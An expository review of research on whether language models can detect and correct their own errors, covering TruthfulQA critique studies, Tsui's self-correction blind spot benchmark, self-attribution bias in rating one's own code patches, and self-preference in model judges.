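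A model can answer in its own words or choose from a list of options. A program can grade a chosen option exactly, but grading a free answer requires a person, another model or a similarity score.

### Choosing convincing wrong answers

Luo and colleagues, most of them at Google, combined the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. The answers came from several sizes of Google's PaLM-2 model, which had so far been trained only to predict the next word.

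They sampled 64 answers to each mathematics and TruthfulQA question and 100 programs for each coding task, about 780,000 in all. They then cut this pool to 3,234 in three steps:

- **One right and one wrong answer.** They kept one of each per question and model size, which left about 15,000. The wrong answer had to be convincing. For mathematics and TruthfulQA, it was the model's most common wrong answer. For code, it was a program that passed most of the tests but failed at least one.
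- **Longer answers.** For mathematics and TruthfulQA, they favored answers with more written reasoning, because flaws in them are harder to find.
- **Moderately difficult questions.** They divided the number of times the right answer came up by the number of times the most common wrong answer did, and kept questions with a ratio near 1.

| Dataset | Ratio of right to wrong answers | Answers kept |
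|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.35 to 1.41 | 1,136 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.35 to 2.83 | 1,016 |
| HumanEval | 1 or less | 1,082 |

For HumanEval, the ratio compares all correct programs with all incorrect ones, since programs have no single answer to count.

The critic reviewed each answer in a new prompt that presented it as a student's work, and wrote an analysis before giving a verdict. On TruthfulQA, the answer included the generator's step-by-step reasoning, so the new context would not have helped much if persuasive arguments are what mislead critics.

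### Verdicts on the three datasets

On GSM8K, larger PaLM-2 models judged their own answers more accurately. On TruthfulQA, all sizes stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The largest model could nevertheless detect some errors on TruthfulQA, doing clearly better than chance when it judged a mix of answers from three sizes of PaLM-2. Larger models were generally good at criticizing smaller ones, which Luo and colleagues attribute to smaller models making more obvious mistakes.

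Self-critique was also poor on HumanEval at every model size. On the full set of programs, which includes those written by other PaLM-2 models, the largest model scored 54.14%. Luo and colleagues note that judging code without running it is hard even for experts, and they expect a critic that can run the code to do much better.

The prompt may also have lowered the HumanEval score. It included an instruction to reject programs that would be far too slow, and one of its three worked examples shows a program rejected only for being slow. But the researchers counted any program that passed the tests as correct, so a critic that followed the instruction could be marked wrong for rejecting a slow program that passed.

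### Filtering answers before a vote

A weak critic can still be useful if its verdicts are combined with other evidence. Researchers often improve a model's accuracy on mathematics problems by sampling many answers and taking the most common one. Luo and colleagues had the model first judge each of its 64 answers and discard those it labelled wrong, then took the most common of the rest.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy, vote only | With self-critique first |
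|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 83.5% | 84.0% |
| PaLM-2, largest size | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.8% | 96.2% |

For PaLM-2, this removed about 16% of the remaining errors. The gains for the other two models are so small that they could be partly due to chance.

The researchers filtered answers only when the vote was close, which for PaLM-2 meant that the second most common answer had more than about half as many votes as the most common one. When nearly all the samples agreed, they did not use the critic, even if the answer was wrong. The method therefore targets occasional errors, and its success on GSM8K doesn't show whether it can detect errors that a model repeats every time.

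### Are false beliefs the cause?

Luo and colleagues suggest that wrong answers on TruthfulQA come largely from false beliefs and wrong answers on GSM8K largely from slips, but they did not test this hypothesis.

The choice of questions makes the hypothesis less convincing. A TruthfulQA question qualified only if the right answer came up at least 0.35 times as often as the most common wrong one, so a question on which a model repeated the same misconception in all 64 samples would be excluded. If the self-critique test used the same filter, the models gave the right answer to these questions fairly often, which is hard to reconcile with a firm false belief. The filter may have let some questions through by mistake, since a TruthfulQA example in the paper has a ratio of 16.

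The filter also favors questions on which a model is unsure. In an analysis without it, PaLM-2 critics were less accurate on such questions, so the filter probably lowered the scores. But the filter doesn't explain why self-critique worked better on GSM8K, where the range of ratios was even narrower.

Another possible explanation is that a critic can recalculate the steps of a mathematical solution, while a claim about a church or a folk remedy often has no steps to check. A critic could then do badly on TruthfulQA without believing the misconception. Researchers could help to distinguish the two explanations by scoring self-critique separately on errors that recur in new sessions and errors that don't.

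### Better answers after reflection

Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, found almost the opposite pattern. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question four times independently and then critique each answer in the same conversation. They then put all four answers and critiques into one conversation and asked the question again. As a control, they did the same without the critiques.

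The researchers used TruthfulQA with free-form answers, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The HotpotQA prompt included the passages, so a wrong answer there is more likely to come from a mistake in reading or reasoning than from a false belief. For TruthfulQA, a program compared the final answers with true and false reference answers using BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity in meaning. For HotpotQA, they checked 1,000 answers by hand. They later repeated the tests on two open models.

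| Model and dataset | Single answer | Four answers, no critiques | Four answers with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 66.8 | 60.7 | 72.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 80.3% | 80.8% | 76.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, TruthfulQA | 60.9 | 58.2 | 63.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, HotpotQA | 61.0% | 62.9% | 57.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, TruthfulQA | 71.5 | 73.9 | 71.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, HotpotQA | 89.8% | 90.9% | 89.2% |

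For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, critiques improved answers about misconceptions and worsened answers about the supplied passages. The false-belief hypothesis would predict the reverse. Mixtral's results are less clear. Its BLEURT score was higher without critiques, but a score based on shared words was higher with them.

Li and colleagues looked for the cause by sorting the HotpotQA questions by difficulty and by how many of GPT-3.5's initial answers were right. Reflection tended to help when most of them were wrong and hurt when most were right. To get more wrong answers, they altered facts in the passages, collected GPT-3.5's answers to the altered versions, and presented them as answers to the originals. In that test, reflection stopped helping once about 20% of the initial answers were right on easy questions, 30% on medium ones and 50% on hard ones. Li and colleagues speculate that reflection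 helped on TruthfulQA because fewer of the initial answers were good.

This pattern could arise even if the model could not detect errors. Changing an answer can only help if all four initial answers are wrong, and can only hurt if all four are right. Without critiques, GPT-3.5 mostly gave its most common earlier answer, and with critiques it did so less often. That alone would improve the results when the most common answer was wrong and worsen them when it was right.

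Li and colleagues also ran a small test that comes closer to measuring detection. They took 20 questions that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly all ten times and 20 that it had always answered correctly, then asked it in the same conversation to rate, from −5 to 5, how well it had understood the question and its answer. It usually gave 4 or 5 in both groups.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies used different models, different answers and different measures, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

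Unlike GPT-3.5, Luo and colleagues' PaLM-2 models had no training as assistants. But PaLM-2 did better on TruthfulQA in another experiment. In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) sampled four free-form answers to each question. They then had the model rate, in a new prompt, whether each answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", much as with P(True). They kept the highest-rated answer to each question and measured how well the ratings of these answers separated right answers from wrong ones.

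PaLM-2 Large had an AUROC of 0.738, while GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) had 0.485, no better than guessing. So the choice of model makes a large difference. PaLM-2 failed in Luo and colleagues' test, but not because it is generally unable to judge its own answers to TruthfulQA questions.

The selection of hard wrong answers is a more plausible cause. Ren and colleagues did not look for convincing errors or balance right and wrong answers within each question. Their AUROC compares answers to different questions, so PaLM-2 could also have scored well by recognizing which questions were hard. Luo and colleagues mostly ruled that out by pairing right and wrong answers to the same question. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* likewise found no significant gain on truthfulness when models chose among their own answers to a question.

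Even where both studies test judgement, Luo and colleagues counted correct verdicts, while Ren and colleagues measured how well ratings ranked the answers. A critic can rank answers well and still approve nearly all of them. Suppose the ratings of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.74. A critic that approves 99% of the right answers would also approve about 92% of the wrong ones, so its accuracy would be only 53% on a set with equal numbers of each. The worked examples in Luo and colleagues' prompt may have reduced this problem, because Kadavath and colleagues found that adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC.

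Li and colleagues measured the quality of the final answer, which is a less direct measure of error detection. Ren and colleagues also measured it for PaLM-2, having the model critique and revise each answer in new prompts. When they used the model's own yes-or-no ratings to pick among the answers, revision raised accuracy from 59.1% to 66.3%. When they used the length-adjusted probability of the text, accuracy rose from 52.8% to 59.1%. The gain was therefore about the same whether or not the model had judged which answer was best.

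This procedure revised every answer, so the model didn't have to distinguish right from wrong ones. The revision prompt also included an example question that falsely assumes Ronald Reagan was assassinated, with a correction saying that he survived. Many TruthfulQA questions contain similar traps, and the example may have taught PaLM-2 to look for them.

A model can sometimes improve its answers without an explicit critique. In a variant of Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 saw its earlier answer, but no critique, each time it answered again. Its BLEURT score on TruthfulQA rose from 66.8 to 70.1 without critiques and to 72.9 with them, so about half the gain came from answering again. Without critiques, however, its score based on shared words fell, so the improvement depends on the measure.

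The most likely explanation is that a model can improve its final answers on TruthfulQA without being good at detecting its errors, and that Luo and colleagues' choice of answers made detection unusually hard. PaLM-2's results fit this explanation, since its verdicts were near chance in one study and its revised answers were better in another. But no experiment has scored both verdicts and revisions on the same TruthfulQA answers, with and without Luo and colleagues' filter, so it is unclear how much each factor contributes.

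### Signs of truth in a model's activations

Researchers can also check a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, for signs that its answer is wrong. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these numbers, such as whether an answer is true. If a probe succeeds where the model's own verdict fails, the activations contain information about truth that is not reflected in the verdict.

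In *Truth Forest*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained probes on true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions. They then shifted LLaMA-7B's activations in the directions associated with true answers while the model wrote new answers. The most successful version raised the share of true answers from 30.6% to 77.2%. They tested each half of the questions with directions learned from the other half.

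The improvement came partly from answers that were true but uninformative. A score that combines truth with informativeness rose less, from 29.6% to 63.2%. On multiple-choice questions, where vagueness doesn't help, accuracy rose only from 25.6% to 31.3%.

Chen and colleagues also looked for a gap between generating and judging. They trained some probes on activations at the end of complete answers, when the model has processed everything it would judge. They trained others on activations at random points within answers, which are more like the model's activations while it is generating an answer. They then ranked attention heads, small components of the model, by how well probes on them separated true answers from false ones. Only about 40% of the top 48 heads were the same for both kinds of probe.

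The researchers call this the first proof of such a gap inside a model, but the evidence is indirect. Different heads may be useful at different positions for reasons unrelated to judging, and the researchers did not ask the model to criticize an answer. The probes also learned from labeled examples, which an ordinary critic doesn't have. Still, shifting the activations had a large effect, which is some evidence that not every TruthfulQA error comes from a firm false belief. It suggests that LLaMA-7B could have avoided some errors without learning new facts, so a good critic might in principle detect them too.

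### Repeated review in newer models

In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) compared free-form answers with multiple choice on a small subset of TruthfulQA. They told six models to review their previous answers five times in a row in the same conversation. Judging by the scores, the test had 95 questions, so each is worth about one percentage point. The table gives accuracy with the simplest prompt before and after the five reviews.

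| Model | Free answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 51.6% → 51.6% | 13.7% → 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 81.1% → 68.4% | 61.1% → 64.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% → 68.4% | 52.6% → 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 72.6% → 78.9% | 52.6% → 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 84.2% → 84.2% | 77.9% → 78.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.1% → 84.2% | 87.4% → 87.4% |

In Rahmani and colleagues' TruthfulQA results, free-answer accuracy averaged over the six models fell after the first review with all three prompting methods, although they describe rapid early gains for free answers. After five reviews, free-answer accuracy was 0.7 to 2.5 points lower than at the start, while multiple-choice accuracy was 2.5 to 5.3 points higher.

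The difference comes from how often the models changed their answers. In free text, they corrected many wrong answers but also replaced many right ones with wrong ones. With fixed options, they rarely did either. The improvement Li and colleagues found on free-text TruthfulQA answers therefore does not reliably extend to other models and procedures.

The question about Mexicans shows that the answer format can affect how quickly a model corrects an error. In free text, Llama 3.1 first answered "The Roman Catholic Church", but after one review in the original conversation it wrote that it had made a mistake and that not all Mexicans are members. When given answer options, the same model moved from one wrong choice to another and picked the right one only at the fifth review.

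### How useful TruthfulQA still is

Strong models now make few errors on TruthfulQA, so a critic has few to detect. Gemini 2.0 Flash, already an old model, got 87.4% of the multiple-choice questions right in the 2025 test and 12 wrong. Catching one more of those 12 errors changes recall by about eight percentage points. A useful test of newer critics would need more questions, or many samples per question.

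Scoring errors also matter more as accuracy rises. Ren and colleagues used a fine-tuned GPT-3 model to grade free-form answers, and report that such a model's grades match human grades on 90 to 95% of them. If a model is right about 85% of the time, grading mistakes on 5 to 10% of answers could account for a sizeable share of its apparent errors. A critic would then lose marks for approving true answers.

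Even the official answers can be debatable. In Luo and colleagues' example, the correct option for "Who are you?" is "I am an artificial intelligence", which is reasonable for an assistant but less obviously right for a pretrained model that is only continuing a text.

TruthfulQA's questions and reference answers have also been public since 2021, so later models may have seen them in training. A critic that has memorized the reference answer can reject a wrong answer without finding any flaw in it. Good self-critique on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a new model would catch its misconceptions on other subjects.

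### Recent results on other facts

For other factual questions, *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains small models to verify their own knowledge, so that they can withhold answers they are likely to get wrong. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.2% of the test questions correctly and 61.6% incorrectly. After one version of the training, it answered 24.4% correctly and 23.6% incorrectly, and withheld answers to the rest.

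The reported shares imply that the trained model withheld about 65% of the answers that would have been wrong and 26% of those that would have been right. Some of this difference may come from the model recognizing hard questions, but it still shows that self-critique on facts need not be near chance.

Davidson and colleagues offer a reason why some factual errors might be detectable. They taught models invented facts, then continued training on unrelated ones. The models' ability to state the original facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and leveled off higher, especially in larger models. A model that can no longer recall a fact may therefore still recognize a wrong answer about it. With misconceptions, the training text itself may support the wrong answer, so self-critique may well work better on half-forgotten facts than on the questions in TruthfulQA.

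## The same error shown as the model's own and as someone else's

A model that approves its own wrong answer may lack the knowledge to correct it, or may have that knowledge and still accept what it wrote. The TruthfulQA studies could not separate these possibilities because none of them showed a model the same answer in two settings. Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* can separate them because it puts an identical error in the user's turn and in the model's own.

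### One error in two places

Tsui built three datasets, each containing only items with an error.

| Dataset | Items | Content |
|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | One-line questions with wrong answers, such as that C is the letter after A |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | School mathematics problems with solutions into which a language model inserted one mistake, leading to a wrong answer |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | Harder mathematics problems with genuine mistakes from model-written solutions |

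One item asks how many ways five Democrats, five Republicans and one independent can sit around a circular table if each party sits together. The faulty solution counts 5!/2 = 60 ways to order the Democrats and ends with 7,200 seatings. The correct count is 5! = 120 for the Democrats and 120 for the Republicans, which gives 28,800 seatings.

In one version of the test, the user's message contains both the problem and the faulty solution, and the model writes a reply. In the other, the user's message contains only the problem, and the model continues from the faulty solution, which appears in its own turn as if it had written it. Nobody asks the model to check anything in either version. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades whether the tested model reaches the right answer. Gemini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all agreed on 95% of a sample of 238 gradings.

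Tsui then calculates

blind spot rate = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

The blind spot rate measures the relative drop in a model's score when the error moves from the user's turn to the model's own, so it doesn't show how many percentage points the model loses. A model that drops from 70% to 25% has a rate of 64%, and so does one that drops from 14% to 5%, although the first loses 45 points and the second only 9. In the actual results, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.1% to 2.0% on PRM800K-SC, a rate of 89%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 99.7% to 42.7% on SCLI5, which is a lower rate, 57%, but a much larger loss in points.

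The main test used 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. Their average blind spot rate was 64.5%. The next table gives their average accuracy on each dataset, including when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| Dataset | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Model's turn, with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
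| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot rate by 89.3%, to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less on the two mathematics datasets.

Results vary widely around the averages. Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the SCLI5 errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B, with its thinking mode off, corrected 0.4%, or about one item. Claude Sonnet 4's blind spot rate averaged 41.4% over the three datasets. The effect also appears outside mathematics. On a task that involves tracking shuffled objects, Qwen3-14B corrected 99.6% of errors in the user's turn and 9.6% in its own.

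### Correcting an error without being asked

The benchmark measures how often a model corrects an answer without being asked. Same-context critique begins with a request to check the answer, so these figures do not measure the gap between same-context and separate-context critique.

The two versions also prompt different responses. When a user sends a problem with a faulty solution, the model has to reply, and an obvious reply is to solve the problem, which is enough to pass. When the faulty solution is in the model's own turn, the answer already looks complete, so the most natural continuation may be to stop. Some of the 64.5% could reflect how rarely models go back to a finished answer, however well they would judge it if asked.

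The effect of "Wait" supports this interpretation, because the word restored most of the lost accuracy even though it contains no information about the error. The models could apparently find and fix many of these errors once prompted to check. A request such as "check your answer" might have a similar effect, in which case the context gap would be much smaller than the blind spot rate.

The results also don't establish that adding "Wait" makes a model a better critic. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so it can't measure how often a model rejects correct answers. A model that abandoned its answer whenever "Wait" was added could score well and still replace many correct answers with wrong ones in ordinary use.

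Finally, the errors are planted, and Tsui describes the 64.5% as a property of the controlled design, not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use. A separate test on natural errors gives only a lower bound.

### Training on polished answers

Tsui's main explanation is that the examples used to train models as assistants rarely show anyone correcting a mistake. The people who write these examples, and those who rate models' answers, prefer polished responses without false starts. A model trained on such responses learns that an assistant's turn doesn't usually contain an error followed by a correction.

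To test this, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of written reasoning, many of which include corrections. The average blind spot rate fell by 76.0%.

| Dataset | Accuracy, model's turn | Accuracy, user's turn | Blind spot rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 13.6% → 61.9% | 79.7% → 67.8% | 83% → 9% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1.9% → 36.3% | 65.2% → 55.6% | 97% → 35% |
| PRM800K-SC | 2.0% → 23.2% | 18.1% → 29.5% | 89% → 21% |

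The model became much better at correcting errors in its own turn, but on SCLI5 and GSM8K-SC it also became worse at correcting errors in the user's turn. That decline lowers the blind spot rate even when self-correction doesn't improve. If the model's accuracy on SCLI5 errors in the user's turn had stayed at 79.7%, its final blind spot rate would have been 22% instead of 9%.

More than 98% of the training examples came from outside mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematical knowledge. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of training can reduce the blind spot, but weaker evidence that a lack of such examples caused it, since the training could work even if the blind spot had another cause.

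Reasoning models also fit this explanation. Their training produces many passages in which they try something, notice a problem and go back, and Tsui found that their blind spot was small or even negative. The Qwen3 models can run with or without thinking on the same weights. Qwen3-14B corrected an average of 11.7% of the errors in its own turn with thinking off and 84.3% with thinking on. Adding "Wait" with thinking off raised the average to 86.8%, so the model had the ability to correct these errors even without thinking. Since many current models reason before they answer, the 64.5% average is a poor guide to how they would do on this test.

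### A direction in the model's activations

Tsui also compared how two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, process their own turn and the user's, and found a direction in their activations, meaning a fixed pattern of change, that distinguishes the two roles. As Chen and colleagues did with truthfulness, Tsui shifted the activations along this direction, towards the state they would be in if the error were the user's, and observed what the models wrote.

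| Model, on GSM8K-SC | Error in model's turn | After a moderate shift | Error in user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 25.8% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0% | 31.4% | 89.5% |

A shift of the same size in a random direction barely changed these results, and a shift in the opposite direction lowered them. Tsui found the direction using GSM8K-SC, but it also increased correction on the other two datasets. The only exception was Qwen2.5 on SCLI5, where the blind spot was already small and the shift had no clear effect.

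This is direct evidence that the model's internal representation of who is speaking affects whether it corrects an error. But the moderate shift recovered only 38% of the difference between the two turns for Llama and 18% for Qwen. Stronger shifts recovered more on GSM8K-SC, but on SCLI5 Llama did worse with the strongest shift than with a moderate one. The direction also doesn't explain why "Wait" works, since adding the word hardly moved the activations along it. Tsui concludes that at least two nearly independent mechanisms are involved. Both models are small, and larger ones may work differently.

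### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's hidden state, the activations it carries while generating text. If h_t is the hidden state at step t, they multiply the effects of all the steps together:

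F_T = J_1 × J_2 × … × J_T, where J_t = ∂h_t / ∂h_(t−1)

The spectral radius of F_T, written ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. When it is below 1, repeated application of F_T makes any disturbance die out. When it is above 1, some disturbances grow. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because its own error then grows until the model cannot detect it. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction when the relative size of its effect on the hidden state is greater than

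κ* = (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The theory does not fit the experiment it is meant to explain. Its proof assumes that an error from outside enters as fixed text, while the model's own error enters as a disturbance in the hidden state. But in Tsui's test, the models under study wrote neither error. Both errors enter as fixed text and differ only in whose turn they appear in.

In the formula for "Wait", a model with a blind spot has ρ of at least 1, so the threshold κ* is zero or negative and any word should be enough to remove the blind spot. Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that the threshold is vacuous in this range. They instead use ρ = 0.95 in their calculation for "Wait", which gives a threshold of 0.026 against an estimated effect of 0.243. But according to their theory, a model with ρ = 0.95 has no blind spot to remove. In the proof, they also derive that the word's effect must be below κ*, then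 conclude that it must be above κ*.

The reported data are inconsistent too. The paper gives an average blind spot rate of 64.5% for four text models without any intervention, which is exactly Tsui's average for 14 models. But it lists their individual rates as 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average 35.7%. The theory therefore adds little to the evidence about the cause. Tsui's training and activation experiments are much stronger evidence, though they explain only part of the effect.

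### Asking for a rating

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring the context gap in *Self-Attribution Bias* because they explicitly ask the model to judge its work. They used SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source software projects, with tests that show whether a proposed code change (a patch) resolves each issue. They chose issues that an older, weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be plausible.

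A model wrote a patch for each issue and rated how likely it was to be correct on a ten-point scale. The researchers varied where the patch appeared:

- in a new context, where the user's message presents it as a proposed patch
- in the model's previous turn, followed by a request from the user to rate it
- in the same turn, where the model writes the patch and then immediately rates it

They compared the ratings with the test results. In a new context, the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the next turn, and to 0.89 in the same turn. For a randomly chosen pair of one passing and one failing patch, the critic would therefore rate the failing one as better about 1% of the time in a new context, 8% in the next turn and 11% in the same turn, counting ties as half.

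Khullar and colleagues found that ratings rose more for incorrect patches than for correct ones, so the two groups overlapped more. This overlap lowered the AUROC, which greater leniency alone would not have done. The original conversation seems to make a model worse at telling its correct patches from its incorrect ones.

### Which model scored 0.99?

The size of this effect is less certain than it appears from the three figures, because the paper is inconsistent about which comparison produced the 0.99. One passage gives it as the result for models rating their own patches in a new context. If that is correct, the 0.99 directly measures separate-context critique, and the context gap is 0.07 for a rating in the next turn and 0.10 for one in the same turn.

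In a later passage, Claude Sonnet 4 is the critic, and 0.99 is its result for code it had not written, shown in either its previous turn or the same turn. On that reading, 0.89 and 0.92 are its results for its own code. The relevant figure's caption describes another arrangement, in which GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both rate GPT-5's code. In the LessWrong post that summarizes *Self-Attribution Bias*, 0.99 is again the result for code from another source, rated in the same turn.

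The statements about the 0.99 could all be true if several conditions gave the same score, or the paper may report one result under two descriptions. If the 0.99 comes only from judging another model's code, the drop to 0.89 doesn't isolate the effect of context, because the origin of the code also changes. If the critic changes too, part of the drop could reflect a difference in the critics' ability.

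Another comparison supports the direction of the effect. The researchers had many pairs of models rate each other's patches, and compared each critic's ratings in a new context with its ratings in the next turn. The increase in the next turn was largest when a model rated its own patch. Khullar wrote in a reply under the post that, in a new context, models were hardly more lenient towards their own patches than towards other models' patches. So the original conversation probably inflates a model's ratings of its own code, but 0.07 to 0.10 is only a tentative estimate of how much this reduces discrimination.

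An AUROC of 0.99 is surprisingly high for judging code by reading it. One commenter on the post noticed that most models rated GPT-5's patches lower than those of the much weaker GPT-5-nano, and wondered whether the ratings contained much information. Such ratings are hard to reconcile with near-perfect separation of passing and failing patches, which is another reason to want a replication.

### Planted text and the model's own text

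Khullar and colleagues found that putting a patch in the critic's own turn raised the patch's correctness ratings mainly when the critic had written it. When another model had written the patch, the increase was usually small or absent. This seems to contradict Tsui's results, where text the model had not written had a large effect once it appeared in the model's turn.

The request for a rating may explain the difference. Tsui's models were not told to look for errors, so much of their blind spot may come from never starting to check. Khullar's models had to evaluate the patch in every condition, and once they did, merely placing someone else's work in their turn had little effect on the verdict. On this view, self-attribution bias is an error of judgment that occurs even when the model does check. The studies also used different models and tasks, so this explanation needs a direct test in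 which Tsui's planted errors are followed by an explicit request to rate the answer.

If position matters mainly for text the model wrote itself, planted errors are a poor test of the context gap. A researcher who used them could find almost no gap and wrongly conclude that a new session is unnecessary.

It is unclear how a model's authorship of a patch affects its rating when the text before the rating has the same form. The model might recognize the patch as something it would write, and the patch's position in the model's own turn might strengthen that signal. Recognition alone seems insufficient, since the same model can see the same patch in a new context without rating it much higher than other models' patches. Khullar and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

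### Saying who wrote the answer

Khullar and colleagues tested whether telling a critic that it wrote a patch biases its ratings. If so, pasting an answer into a new session with the words "you wrote this" would bring the problem back. The critic rated how much security risk the patch carried, not whether it was correct, after being told that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. A given critic's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point out of ten. The effect was much larger when a patch that the model had really written was placed in its own turn.

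This suggests that presenting the answer as a student's work, as Luo and colleagues' prompt does, may matter less than putting it in a new context. By the same reasoning, a user who stays in the original conversation and writes "pretend someone else wrote this" might gain little, though the researchers tested the stated authorship only in new contexts.

Varying how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason had no consistent effect on the bias in its ratings of security risk. In Tsui's tests, however, reasoning models did much better at correcting planted mistakes. While reasoning, a model can often solve a school mathematics problem again from scratch and compare the two answers, but it has no equally simple way to verify a software patch by reasoning alone. The evidence on reasoning length comes from one model and one kind of rating, so it may not apply to judgments of correctness.

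The researchers also removed the model's reasoning from the conversation before it gave its later rating, so the bias arose even though the model could not reread the reasoning behind the patch. In newer models that keep earlier reasoning in context, the bias could be larger if that reasoning is persuasive, or smaller if it contains doubts.

### Committing to an option

A multiple-choice experiment in the same paper measures how a model's ratings change after it commits to an answer. The model rated every option from 0 to 10, chose one, then rated all the options again. The questions about correctness included 1,200 on mathematics, biology, chemistry and physics from MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Another 1,000 were synthetic and unanswerable, so that knowledge of the right answer could not explain a change in the ratings.

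An option's rating might rise after the model chooses it simply because the prompt has drawn attention to it. To account for this, the researchers also presented the other options as the selected one. Suppose an option's rating rises by one point when the prompt presents it as selected but the model didn't choose it, and by two points when the model did. One point would then be due to the presentation and the other to the model's preference for its own choice.

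Models tended to raise the rating of the option they had chosen, though the effect was weaker than for code and differed more between models. This fits the idea that a model favors an answer more after giving it, but it is not another measurement of the context gap, because no condition moved the second rating to a new session. Even in the baseline condition, the model chose and rated in a single response, and the prompt only avoided describing the choice as the model's own.

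### Liking one's own style

Both effects differ from self-preference, which can occur in a new session. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-preference as a model scoring its own outputs higher than other texts that people consider equally good. In the paper's experiments, GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own text from that of people and other models with some accuracy. When models were fine-tuned to change this ability, those that recognized their own text better also favored it more.

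That study compares different texts, while the experiments on the blind spot and self-attribution keep the text the same and change its position. Opening a new session to avoid bias changes the text's position but not its style, so a critic may still favor phrasing that it finds familiar. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes self-preference to models giving higher scores to text they find predictable, as they do their own.

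But some apparent self-preference is probably ordinary error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model judging answers to a question it cannot solve may pick its own wrong answer because it cannot tell which is right. The paper therefore compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for another model's wrong answer. Against this baseline, only 51% of the examples in previous findings remained statistically significant.

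If genuine self-preference raises a model's ratings of all its own answers equally, it does not make the model worse at ranking them. But a critic with a fixed pass mark would then accept more wrong answers, whether in the original session or a new one.

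## Natural mistakes reviewed in the same conversation and in a new one

In ordinary use, people want a model to find its own natural mistakes, not planted ones. Many studies of natural mistakes test review only in the original conversation or only in a new one, so comparing the two settings often means comparing different models and tasks as well.

### Review in the same conversation

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review their answer, and then answer again in light of the review. The models did this up to twice per question. The questions came from GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning) and a version of HotpotQA without the supporting passages. For GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, the default review prompt said that the answer could be correct or incorrect and asked the model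 to identify any serious problems.

| Model | Dataset | Before review | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
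| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Accuracy fell in every row. Some of the losses amount to a few questions, because every model except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 per dataset. GPT-4 Turbo's drop from 91.5% to 90.0%, for example, is three questions. Llama 2's losses are much too large to be due to chance.

Other prompts did not help. With "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", Llama 2 lost only 4 points on GSM8K after one review, but its accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell to 24.0%, where guessing among the five options would give 20%. Llama 2 would have done far better by keeping all its first answers, so the request for a review evidently led it to change answers whether or not they were wrong.

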